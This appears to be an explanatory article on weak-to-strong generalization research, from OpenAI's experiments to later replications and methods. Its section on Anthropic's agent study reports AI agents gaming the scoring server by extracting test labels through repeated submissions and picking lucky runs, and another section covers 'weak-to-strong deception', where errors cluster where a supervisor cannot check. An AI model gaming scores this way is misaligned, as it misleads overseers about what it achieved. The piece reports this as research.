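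The researchers also tried many standard techniques for training on unreliable labels, mostly without success. They saw no significant improvement from restricting how far the student's weights could change, averaging the weights during training, or using a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels. They did not tune each technique carefully, so some might work with more effort. When the research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models and a range of methods, only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

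Burns and colleagues also tried discarding doubtful labels, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, say that such filtering may lower the quality of the remaining questions, so the student does poorly on hard ones.

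### Moving up in small steps

Bootstrapping replaces one large jump in ability with several smaller ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Alignment researchers had discussed the idea for years as a possible way to align superhuman systems. People would align a system slightly smarter than themselves and use it to help align the next one.

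For chess, the researchers placed two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student and used a new set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. With this bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as students grew, whereas it had levelled off with ordinary fine-tuning.

An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose four models have ceilings of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the weakest is the original supervisor. If it supervises the largest model directly and recovers 5% of the gap, the largest model scores 23%. If each model instead supervises the next and each step recovers 40% of its own gap, the second model scores 28%, the third about 41% and the largest about 56%. The overall PGR is 0.61 instead of 0.05.

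In preliminary tests, bootstrapping improved results only slightly on language tasks and not at all on the preference data. Burns and colleagues suggest that it helped in chess because chess was the only setting where PGR fell as the gap between the weak and strong models widened.

This is probably only part of the explanation. In the invented example, if every jump recovered 10% of its gap regardless of size, three steps would still recover about 19% overall, compared with 10% for one. Later steps on the preference data may have recovered less because each student passed on mistakes learned from its supervisor. The improvement may also have been too small to notice. If the whole gap were ten points of accuracy, the difference between 10% and 19% would be less than one point.

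### Preparing the student for preference data

Generative fine-tuning was the only usable method that helped with reward modelling. Before using any weak labels, the researchers trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and replies in the preference data. They included both good and bad replies, without indicating which ones people had preferred. They aimed to make the student more familiar with this kind of text so that it could more easily detect differences in the quality of replies.

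This step also improved models trained on the real human preferences, so Burns and colleagues raised the ceiling to match. Even against this higher ceiling, PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, a large improvement on the starting figure of around 10%, but most of the gap remained.

Some of the benefit may have come from information that would not be available in real weak supervision. People or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the student could have learned from better work than its supervisor could produce. The researchers suggest repeating the test with replies from weaker models only.

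### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited data and training time, a student that keeps reducing its loss through ordinary fine-tuning should end up reproducing the supervisor exactly, mistakes included, and its PGR would be zero. In the talk, Burns and colleagues said that adding data had lowered PGR in some cases.

Overfitting usually means that a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. That generally takes several epochs, or passes through the training data. Here the student could overfit within the first epoch, before it had seen any example twice. It was learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes, and these carried over to new questions.

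When the supervisor and student were far apart in size, the student often overfit, with its accuracy on the preference data rising at first and then starting to fall well before the end of one epoch. Accuracy usually kept improving throughout the epoch if the two were close in size, but the wide gaps are more relevant to supervising future systems.

To measure this effect, the researchers found the point in each training run when the student was most accurate, judged against the correct answers. Stopping there would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference data and, compared with the end of training, by about 15 points on language tasks. Combined with generative fine-tuning, stopping there brought PGR on the preference data to about 30% to 40%.

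Burns and colleagues call this "cheating", because a developer can find the best moment only by checking the student against the correct answers, which nobody would have when using the method for its intended purpose. The measured benefit is also slightly too high, since the best of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance.

A developer could instead stop when the student best predicts the weak labels on questions kept out of training. The researchers did this in their main language experiments, but this method recovered about 10 points less than stopping based on the correct answers. Weak labels are a poor guide because a student that starts to copy the supervisor's mistakes appears to improve.

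The confidence loss reduced the problem. On language tasks with a wide gap, stopping by the correct answers instead of the weak labels had added 15 points, but with the confidence loss it added only about 5. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) later found a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model. It proves that, with plenty of data, a student can outperform its supervisor if training stops early. In experiments with the same model, accuracy often fell to the supervisor's level or below with further training.

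### How much did the students copy?

The researchers also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. On a yes-or-no task, let *w* be the supervisor's accuracy, *r* the share of its correct answers that the student repeats, and *m* the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. Then:

student's accuracy = *w* · *r* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *m*)

agreement = *w* · *r* + (1 − *w*) · *m*

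A perfect student would repeat all the supervisor's correct answers and none of its mistakes, so its rate of agreement with the supervisor would equal the supervisor's accuracy. Agreement above that level means the student is copying mistakes. The table shows two invented students of a supervisor that is right 70% of the time.

| Invented example | Correct answers repeated | Mistakes repeated | Agreement | Student's accuracy |
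|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies many mistakes | 95% | 60% | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Copies few mistakes | 95% | 30% | 75.5% | 87.5% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, as in the second row, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, which means the student had learned the real task better than the labels it was trained on.

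Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. They suggest that the errors of a much smaller model may be hard to reproduce, at least with limited training data.

Students also seem to have learned more from weak labels than their answers showed. The researchers tested this on some of the language tasks with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A probe trained on correct answers was 72% accurate on the original large model and 78% accurate on the model fine-tuned on weak labels, so the weak labels had made correct answers easier to find inside the model. Full fine-tuning on correct answers reached 82%. The probe needed correct answers for its own training, so it is not yet a way to train a model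 without them.

How much a student gains depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels as well as their number. In a simplified test on science questions, the researchers made the labels as accurate as a weak supervisor's but placed the mistakes at random. The student did much better than its labels, because random mistakes follow no pattern that it could learn. When they built the supervisor so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly, the student barely improved on it.

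In the most extreme test, the researchers made the weak supervisor trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's answer. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the confidence-loss result varied widely between tasks. The better results on the original tasks therefore depended partly on GPT-4 being bad at predicting a small model's mistakes, and a superhuman model may be much better at predicting people's mistakes.

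## How does OpenAI's setup differ from supervising a system smarter than people?

Burns and colleagues name two main differences between their experiment and the real problem, and both probably make the results look too good. First, a future system may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, but nobody trained GPT-4 to predict a small language model's answers. Second, GPT-4 had read human answers to questions much like those in the tests, while a system that knows more than people may have learned things nobody wrote down. Later work has strengthened the first concern more than the second.

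### When the student can predict its supervisor

Burns and colleagues call the first difference imitation saliency. A concept is salient to a model if the model represents it clearly and can easily use it. Suppose doctors label medical claims as true or false, and tend to accept false claims that come with a plausible explanation. A model trained on a great deal of medical writing may represent what doctors believe at least as clearly as what is true, so training it on their labels could lead it to report either. GPT-4 was much less likely to have learned which medical claims a particular small model would get wrong.

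Training favours predicting the supervisor whenever the student is able to. Suppose the labels are right 80% of the time. A student that knows the truth but can't predict the mistakes does best by giving the true answer a probability of 80%. Its average loss per label is then:

−(0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

If the mistakes in the weak labels are predictable, a student that learns to predict them too can bring its loss close to zero. If the mistakes are random, no student can do this, and the best strategy is to predict the correct answers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a related result in a simplified mathematical setting, where a student trained on biased weak labels does not converge on the right answers, however much data it gets.

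How often a student repeats its supervisor's mistakes can have a large effect on PGR, even among students with equal knowledge of the task. The previous section compared two invented students of a supervisor that is right 70% of the time. If their ceiling is 90%, the one that repeats 30% of the mistakes has a PGR of about 0.88, and the one that repeats 60% has a PGR of about 0.43. A student that repeats 90% has a PGR slightly below zero.

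In OpenAI's experiment, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and they agreed with their supervisors less overall on all three kinds of task. The large students scored well partly because they were bad at predicting small models. A system trained on human writing will probably be good at predicting people, which weakens the experiment's analogy to people supervising a smarter system.

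The paper's appendix reports experiments on how much this matters. As the previous section described, students easily overcame random mistakes but learned little when they could copy the supervisor exactly. In another version, the researchers started with a supervisor that the student could copy exactly and then flipped some of its labels at random. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips, filtering out the random mistakes but keeping the systematic ones. Human mistakes are presumably a mixture of random and systematic ones, and only the random ones would disappear this way.

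The researchers also made several sets of labels that were all as accurate as a real weak supervisor's but had mistakes in different places. In one set the mistakes were on the longest questions, and in another they were on the questions that the ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence. Students' scores varied widely between sets. Students learned the mistakes on long questions much faster than a small model's usual mistakes, but when the mistakes were random, their accuracy often kept rising throughout training. So a supervisor's accuracy isn't enough to predict how well its student will do.

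The most extreme test put the supervisor's answer in the question, which reduced PGR to almost nothing. This test overstates the problem, since even a superhuman model would have to work out what a person would say. Ordinary weak-to-strong training probably understates it, and the paper includes no estimate of where human supervision of a future system would fall between the two.

A more recent experiment suggests that models can confuse what someone believes with what is true. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use either no labels or labels only for much easier questions. In one test, a model had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Mentioning the character's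 opinion harmed performance more than superficial changes such as extra punctuation. In another, the task was to sort public statements by factual accuracy, but most methods sorted them by political leaning.

No method that Canavan and colleagues tried was reliable. They deliberately planted or selected these distractions, so the results don't show how often such failures would happen in practice. They did not train on a weak supervisor's labels. Labels from people who shared the character's opinion would presumably make such failures more likely, because the opinion would fit the labels better than the truth would.

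### Answers the student has already read

The second difference is pretraining leakage. One of the 22 language datasets consists of simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues think GPT-4's training text very likely contained similar questions, with answers, in some form. If so, the weak labels only had to point GPT-4 towards something it had already seen people do well.

A future system might learn by trial and error to write software too complicated for anyone to follow. It may be able to tell which of its programs are dangerous, but no forum post or textbook contains that judgement. The knowledge would be latent, meaning that the system uses it without having seen it stated. Latent knowledge may be harder to bring out with flawed labels. If so, a PGR of 50% on science questions is weak evidence of what the same method would recover on the software.

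Even the chess test had some leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, though only between players rated 1800 or higher, who are strong amateurs or better. Solving the puzzles required finding the best move, which such players don't always choose, so the data contained good play but not necessarily the answers. PGR was lower on chess than on the language tasks when the gap between models was wide. Less leakage might be one reason, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to tell.

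The paper's vision experiment removes much of the leakage because its two student models were trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without any labels. AlexNet, an older image classifier from 2012, labelled 40,000 photographs. The researchers left the students unchanged and used these labels to train only a simple classifier on top of each. On 10,000 other photographs, both students beat AlexNet, recovering 58% and 42% of the gap.

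These scores are close to the typical result on language tasks, so leakage can't be the whole explanation for OpenAI's success. However, people easily recognise objects in photographs, and a simple classifier on top of a fixed model is less able to learn its supervisor's mistakes than a fully fine-tuned GPT-4. The experiment shows that weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model never saw expressed in words, but it doesn't test whether they can bring out knowledge that people lack.

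Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tracked the effect of pretraining using copies of two open models saved throughout the process, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They had smaller models from the same families label which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless, then trained each saved copy on those labels. On the helpfulness data, roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia did not outperform the smaller model that supervised them. Later copies did better, until the scores levelled off.

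The paper also gives a mathematical explanation for why the scores level off. In its simplified model, the upper bound on the student's error approaches a floor that includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ limits how far the supervisor's bias can push the student off course and μ measures how strongly training pulls it towards the truth. Doubling φ quadruples this term. Pretraining gets the student close enough to the right answer for that pull to work, but more training on the same labels does not remove the floor.

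These results confirm that weak labels work by building on what pretraining taught the student, but they don't show how much of that is leakage. A later checkpoint of Pythia has been trained on more human opinions about helpful and harmful behaviour, but it is also better at language in general. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to pretrain a model on text with everything related to the task removed.

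### Other simplifications

The experiment also made the problem simpler in several practical ways.

| Simplification | What it leaves out | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly yes-or-no questions and choices between two replies | Essays, programs and long series of actions | Unclear |
| No reinforcement learning against the finished reward model | A chatbot that learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes | Too optimistic |
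| Weak supervisors trained on correct answers | Tasks for which nobody has correct answers | Probably too optimistic |
| Correct answers consulted while developing the methods | Development without an answer key | Too optimistic, but less so for GPT-4 and the half of the language tasks held out |

The weak supervisors were trained on correct answers to both easy and hard questions of the kind they would later label. People supervising a future system might have reliable answers only for easy questions. To imitate this, Burns and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and used its answers to rank the questions by difficulty. Models trained on correct answers to only the easiest 30% or 50% did well on the harder ones. But GPT-4's ranking was unreliable, so some of the "hard" questions may have been easy. In the chess test described earlier, where the difficulty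 ratings came from human players, training on easy puzzles did not help with the hardest ones.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, moved beyond classification to tasks that take many steps. A weak model attempted each task repeatedly, and a strong model learned from both the successes and the failures. The strong model sometimes did better than when it was trained on expert demonstrations. The test environment scored the attempts by objective criteria, so the weak model did not have to judge them. This shows that a strong model can learn from a weak model's experience when reliable feedback is available, but the supervisor of a superhuman system might not have such feedback.

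### Mistakes that both models make

A student can also fail because it already makes the same mistakes as its supervisor, in which case the labels cannot correct it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap. For yes-or-no answers, the simplest form of their measure is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

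Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on 82% of questions, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and they would both be wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%.

The researchers trained 12 supervisor-student pairs of small open models on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, using the confidence loss. Students improved more on tasks where their mistakes had overlapped less with the supervisor's before training. The correlation was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 once they allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove that different mistakes cause larger gains.

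Among 130 other models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If models' mistakes keep growing more similar, a new model may gain less from an earlier model's labels.

One finding is more encouraging for human supervision. Goel and colleagues found that the student correctly answered 42% of the questions that the weak supervisor got right but the strong ceiling model got wrong, so it may have learned something from the supervisor that the strong model did not know. Some of these answers could be lucky, since the questions had only two options. But if the effect is real, training on correct answers does not set a true upper limit on the student's performance, and people who know things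 a future system does not could teach it more than PGR suggests.

### Bad behaviour where the supervisor can't check

PGR measures how many mistakes a student makes but not whether its supervisor could notice them. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied where the mistakes occur. A weak model taught a stronger one to prefer harmless replies, while the strong model was also trained on a competing goal. In one version, the training directly rewarded the strong model for preferring harmful replies. In a more realistic version, the strong model also learned from data about helpfulness.

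The researchers calculated what share of the new mistakes caused by the second goal were on questions that the strong model could answer and the weak model could not. They counted a model as able to answer a question if, after training on correct labels, it gave the correct answer a probability of at least 75%. If the second goal caused 100 new mistakes and 40 were on such questions, the score would be 0.4.

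When the models served as reward models, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5 with the smallest supervisor. The scores rose as the gap between the models widened. Part of the rise is automatic, because a more capable student knows more things its supervisor doesn't, but the scores grew faster than this explains. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not help. Having an intermediate model learn from the weak one and then teach the strong one lowered the scores somewhat.

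Yang and colleagues call this "weak-to-strong deception", but the experiment doesn't show that the student was trying to deceive. When the supervisor can't answer a question, its label is uncertain or wrong and does little to hold the student to the right answer. The second goal would then cause most of its damage on those questions, even if the student couldn't tell which questions its supervisor could answer. Either way, the supervisor would find few mistakes in the work it could check and wrongly conclude that the rest was just as good.

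### People as supervisors

A more direct test would use human labels on a task where a model is better than people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such task, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time on the test posts. The model scored about 80% when it received correct examples, but examples labelled by the annotators did not bring out its full ability.

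This is what we would expect if weak human supervision limits a strong model, but it is not good evidence of imitation. The annotators labelled only 48 examples for the model's prompt and got about 54% of them right. Labels barely better than guessing give a model little to learn from, whether or not it can predict human mistakes. The researchers also put the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them.

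The same paper describes a method in which the model chooses labels that fit together, which reached about 80% with no human labels. It works only when the intended concept is already salient to the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model could not have inferred this preference from the task. People would therefore still have to specify what they want, even from a model that knows far more than they do.

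Wen and colleagues also included the reinforcement learning step that OpenAI left out. They used the model's own labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. This is encouraging, but another reward model scored the assistants, and the labels did not come from a weak supervisor.

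### If each model supervises the next

The analogy may be closer than these differences suggest if developers use bootstrapping, so that people never have to supervise a vastly superior system directly. After the first step, a weaker AI model would supervise a stronger one, as in OpenAI's experiment.

Burns and colleagues aimed only to align the first model capable of doing alignment research, and then use it to help align more capable systems. They suggest that the gap between supervisor and model might then be at most a factor of about 10,000 in effective computation, compared with ten million between the smallest and largest models they tested. The plan assumes that AI improves gradually enough to leave time for the research, and that the pretrained models do not already have goals of their own that they would hide.

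Some evidence suggests that a chain of supervisors can work. In OpenAI's experiment, small steps from one supervisor to the next helped with chess, but hardly at all with language tasks or preference data. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports improvements in general knowledge, mathematics and chess over several rounds in which each trained student became the next teacher. In each round, a separate network filtered out labels that were probably wrong. That network had to learn from a small set of correct labels, and such labels may not exist for tasks beyond human ability.

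In a chain, people still supervise the first model, and imitation saliency matters most at that step. If the first model learns to reproduce human mistakes, it may pass them on to its successors. Later steps may also be less safe than OpenAI's experiment suggests. GPT-4 had little practice at predicting small models, but developers now train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. A student trained on millions of its supervisor's answers could become very good at predicting the supervisor's mistakes.

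## Have later methods closed the weak-to-strong gap?

One later experiment closed nearly all of the gap, but only on small models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of AI agents had recovered 97% of the gap on chat preference data, compared with 23% for the best method its researchers had tuned by hand. OpenAI's student models had usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap on this kind of data. On Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, one of the agents' methods raised the score by only half a point, which is within the noise.

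### Replication on open models

Before Anthropic's study, researchers had proposed many changes to OpenAI's training procedure, but few helped consistently. In 2024 EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The team used 25 language datasets, nearly all of them OpenAI's, and excluded four on which every model was almost perfect. The student did better than its supervisor on each of the other 21, so the basic effect also occurs in models other than OpenAI's.

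The team then tried to increase the effect. In one test, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama learned from the new labels. The student was more accurate than its supervisor, so its labels should have been better, but two rounds brought no consistent improvement. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal activity and used them to predict answers, discard the most doubtful labels, or replace all the labels. All three methods did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

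The confidence loss, OpenAI's most successful remedy for language tasks, beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average benefit was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The drops on the other five datasets must therefore have been large compared with the typical gain. EleutherAI points out that its models were in the size range where OpenAI had seen little effect from this method, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's success with GPT-4.

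These failures may all have happened because ordinary training had already brought out nearly everything Llama knew about the tasks. But the results also varied a lot between datasets. EleutherAI concludes from this that anyone who used weak-to-strong training on a superhuman model would have to check whether it had worked, using something more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

### Ignoring the supervisor when the student knows better

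A newer method uses weak labels only when the student is not confident enough in its own answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a strong model to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

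They tested this on three of OpenAI's language tasks, with Qwen-14B as the student and either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor.

| Supervisor | Task | PGR, ordinary training | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Science questions | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | Yes-or-no reading questions | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | Commonsense reading | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
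| Qwen-1.8B | Science questions | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Yes-or-no reading questions | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Commonsense reading | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Selective training did best every time, but it left most of the gap open on both reading tasks. It also recovered less when the supervisor was GPT-2, the weaker of the two supervisors. On the yes-or-no questions with Qwen-1.8B, it barely beat a different loss function, with 83.39% accuracy compared with 83.33%.

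A more basic limitation is that the student needs questions with correct answers to learn when it can answer correctly. Lang and colleagues took these from ARC, another set of science questions, and hope that this ability will carry over to harder subjects where nobody has an answer key. They tested this by measuring how often the trained model gave a higher estimate to a question it could answer than to one it couldn't, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 89% on other science questions and about 80% on the two reading tasks. On school mathematics problems, the subject furthest from its training, it scored 48%, no better than guessing. As with OpenAI's confidence loss, a student that is confidently wrong would reinforce its own mistakes.

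### Better examples from the weak supervisor

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* tries to improve the quality of the supervisor's output. The weak model writes chatbot replies for the strong model to learn from, instead of choosing between answers. The method uses two versions of the weak model, one from before preference training and one from after. When generating each reply, it favours words to which the later version assigns a much higher probability than the earlier one does. The difference between the two reflects what the weak model learned from preference training, rather than habits it already had.

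Each candidate word gets the score:

(1 − α) · ln(*p*_after / *p*_before) + α · ln(*p*_after)

Suppose the trained version gives one word a probability of 0.30 and another 0.20, while the untrained version gives them 0.30 and 0.05. Ordinary sampling favours the first word. With α = 0.4, the second word scores higher (0.19 against −0.48) because preference training made it four times as likely. The strong model first learns to imitate the resulting replies, then to prefer them to its own.

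*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports large improvements. With a 3B supervisor, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on two chatbot benchmarks rose from 35.2 to 52.7, while imitating the trained supervisor's ordinary replies raised it only to 35.9. These scores can't be converted to a PGR because they are win rates against other models' replies and the paper has no ceiling model trained on correct labels. The supervisor also wasn't clearly weaker than the 7B model, since after standard preference training it scored 37.8 on the same benchmarks, slightly above the 7B model's initial 35.2.

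The benefit shrank as the gap between the models grew. A 7B supervisor improved a 7B student much more than a 1.5B supervisor did. OpenAI's chess results and the GPT-2 rows in the table above follow the same pattern.

### Nine agents and one score

In the Anthropic study, Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers chose this pair because the gap in ability was large, the supervisor was better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours.

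The main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Some of the test data came from the same datasets as the training data and some from different ones, to check whether what the student had learned applied more generally. The researchers also prepared tasks that involved judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and whether code was correct.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation (where the student's own judgements replace the labels), and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. The best PGR was 0.23.

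Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had its own workspace, the code for the existing methods and a vague starting direction, such as looking at the student's internal activity or giving some examples more weight. The agents thought up methods, wrote the code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. They had no access to the correct labels, so to test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, the best method had reached a PGR of 0.97.

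According to Anthropic's news post about the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents that weren't given different starting directions soon settled on similar ideas. They reached almost three times the human score, compared with more than four times for agents that were. A fixed workflow also made the agents less effective. Without one, they tended to run a small experiment before committing to a full training run.

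The comparison favored the AI agents over the two researchers. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also had far more working hours, started from the researchers' code and had unlimited access to the test score. Still, the comparison shows that 0.23 was far below what these two models could do, which nobody could have known from the earlier results.

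### How the discovered methods work

The technical post describes five of the agents' methods. None of them is the one that scored 0.97.

| Method | Main idea | PGR on chat data |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Find a consistent signal inside the student, then adjust the student until its answers are confident and don't depend on the order of the replies | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimate when the supervisor is wrong and correct its labels | 0.78 |
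| Overlap density | Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own grouping of similar examples | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Train on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Soften the labels on examples that the student learns least from | 0.62 |

The EM posterior method deserves a closer look because it is the one that the researchers later tried on Claude Sonnet 4. It works like this:

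1. The untrained student compares the two replies in each example, A and B. It does this several times, with differently worded prompts and with the replies in both orders. The program records how strongly it prefers A each time.
2. For each example, the program notes how confident the supervisor was, how strongly the student preferred one reply on average, how much that preference changed with the wording, and whether the two models agreed.
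3. From these it estimates how reliable the supervisor is on examples of that kind. Let *t* be the probability that the supervisor chooses A when A really is better, and *f* the probability that it chooses A when B is better.
4. The program combines the supervisor's label with the student's own opinion to produce a corrected label.
5. The student trains on the corrected labels. Its new predictions then replace its original opinions, and the program estimates the supervisor's reliability and corrects the labels again. It does this twice.

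Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. If the student initially gives A a probability *q* of being better, and the supervisor chooses A, the corrected probability is:

*q t* / [*q t* + (1 − *q*) *f*]

Suppose the student favours B, with *q* = 0.3, but the supervisor labels the example A. If the supervisor is reliable on such examples, with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the corrected probability of A is 0.79 and the label stays A. If the supervisor is barely better than guessing, with *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.5, the probability is 0.34 and the label changes to B. OpenAI's confidence loss also combines the supervisor's label with the student's prediction, but it gives the supervisor the same weight on every example at a given point in training.

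It may seem impossible to estimate the supervisor's error rates without knowing any correct answers. The student's opinions make it possible. Imagine a group of examples where the student gives A a 90% chance of being better, and another group where it gives A a 10% chance. The supervisor chooses A in 76% of cases where the student favours A and in 44% of cases where the student favours B. If the student's probabilities are accurate, then:

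0.9*t* + 0.1*f* = 0.76

0.1*t* + 0.9*f* = 0.44

The only solution is *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.4. The real method fits these rates to all the examples at once and lets them vary with the features from step 2, but the principle is the same.

The calculation goes wrong if the two models share a bias. If both prefer longer replies, for example, they will often agree on the wrong answer, and the program will count their agreement as evidence that the supervisor is reliable. This is another form of the problem of overlapping mistakes from the previous section.

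The 0.93 method depends even less on the supervisor. It searches the student's internal activity for a direction that gives consistent answers when the order of the two replies is swapped. The direction separates the replies into two groups but doesn't show which group is better, so the method picks the interpretation that agrees with most of the weak labels. The labels also affect which examples the student trains on. The final stage doesn't use the labels. It makes small random changes to the student and keeps the ones that make its answers more confident and consistent.

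Burns and colleagues had hoped for something like this, where weak labels only point to a concept the student already has. But an answer can be consistent and confident and still be wrong. Canavan and colleagues, who tested related methods on data with planted distractions, warn that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic because they used idealized datasets. They add that such failures could go unnoticed when there are no correct labels to compare against.

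The method that reached 0.93 also averages the predictions of 16 trained students. Such averages are usually more accurate than a single model, so if the ceiling is a single model trained on correct labels, some of the recovered gap comes from averaging rather than from better use of weak supervision.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it could ignore the supervisor. In the code task, some agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right. Others ran the code to see whether it worked. These tricks made no use of weak supervision, so the researchers ran the main search on chat data, where such tricks were harder to find.

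Agents also exploited the scoring server. If an agent changes its answer to one test question and the PGR rises, the new answer must be correct. Agents used this to extract the labels of the questions they were least sure about. They also trained the same method repeatedly with different random seeds, kept whichever model happened to score best, and used that model to train the next one.

Researchers normally check a method on a validation set as often as they like during development, then on a separate test set once at the end, so that the final score doesn't reflect choices made to suit the test questions. Anthropic's agents could submit as many predictions as they wanted, and they used each PGR they received to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set.

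Selecting the best of many runs inflates scores even when nobody cheats. If chance moves a method's PGR by a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 100 equally good runs will score about 0.10 too high on average. An error that size could not explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it makes a smaller difference, such as that between 0.90 and 0.97, hard to interpret.

The researchers found that limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and kept gaming the system. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected, but it may not have caught them all, because none of the researchers had predicted these tricks and the agents found new ones after each patch. The researchers concluded that methods found this way need testing on entirely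 new datasets.

### Transfer to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers ran such a test with two methods that the agents had developed on chat data. They could adjust settings for the new tasks but not change the methods. The 0.97 method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The mathematics score is the best evidence that the method's success was real, because labels extracted from the chat test would not help with mathematics problems. Even the code score was about twice that of the best method tuned by people.

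The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student model's predictions before any training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

The test on a production model was less successful. The researchers applied the EM posterior method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and a dataset about which chatbot replies are more helpful. Their best version improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

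Wen and colleagues traced the problem to the student's initial judgments, because the base model showed only a weak preference when asked to choose between A and B. In the formula above, if *q* is 0.5, the corrected probability becomes *t* / (*t* + *f*), which is above 0.5 whenever the supervisor is better than guessing. The label therefore never flips, however unreliable the supervisor is, and the student trains on the same choices as before, only with different degrees of confidence.

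The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge and that the method may be sound. They asked the model to answer with a single letter, and did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to each full reply. Their explanation is plausible because models often judge better after reasoning, but they have not reported testing it. The failure on code had a similar cause, and both cases suggest that some of these methods work well only when the student can give roughly the right answer without being taught.

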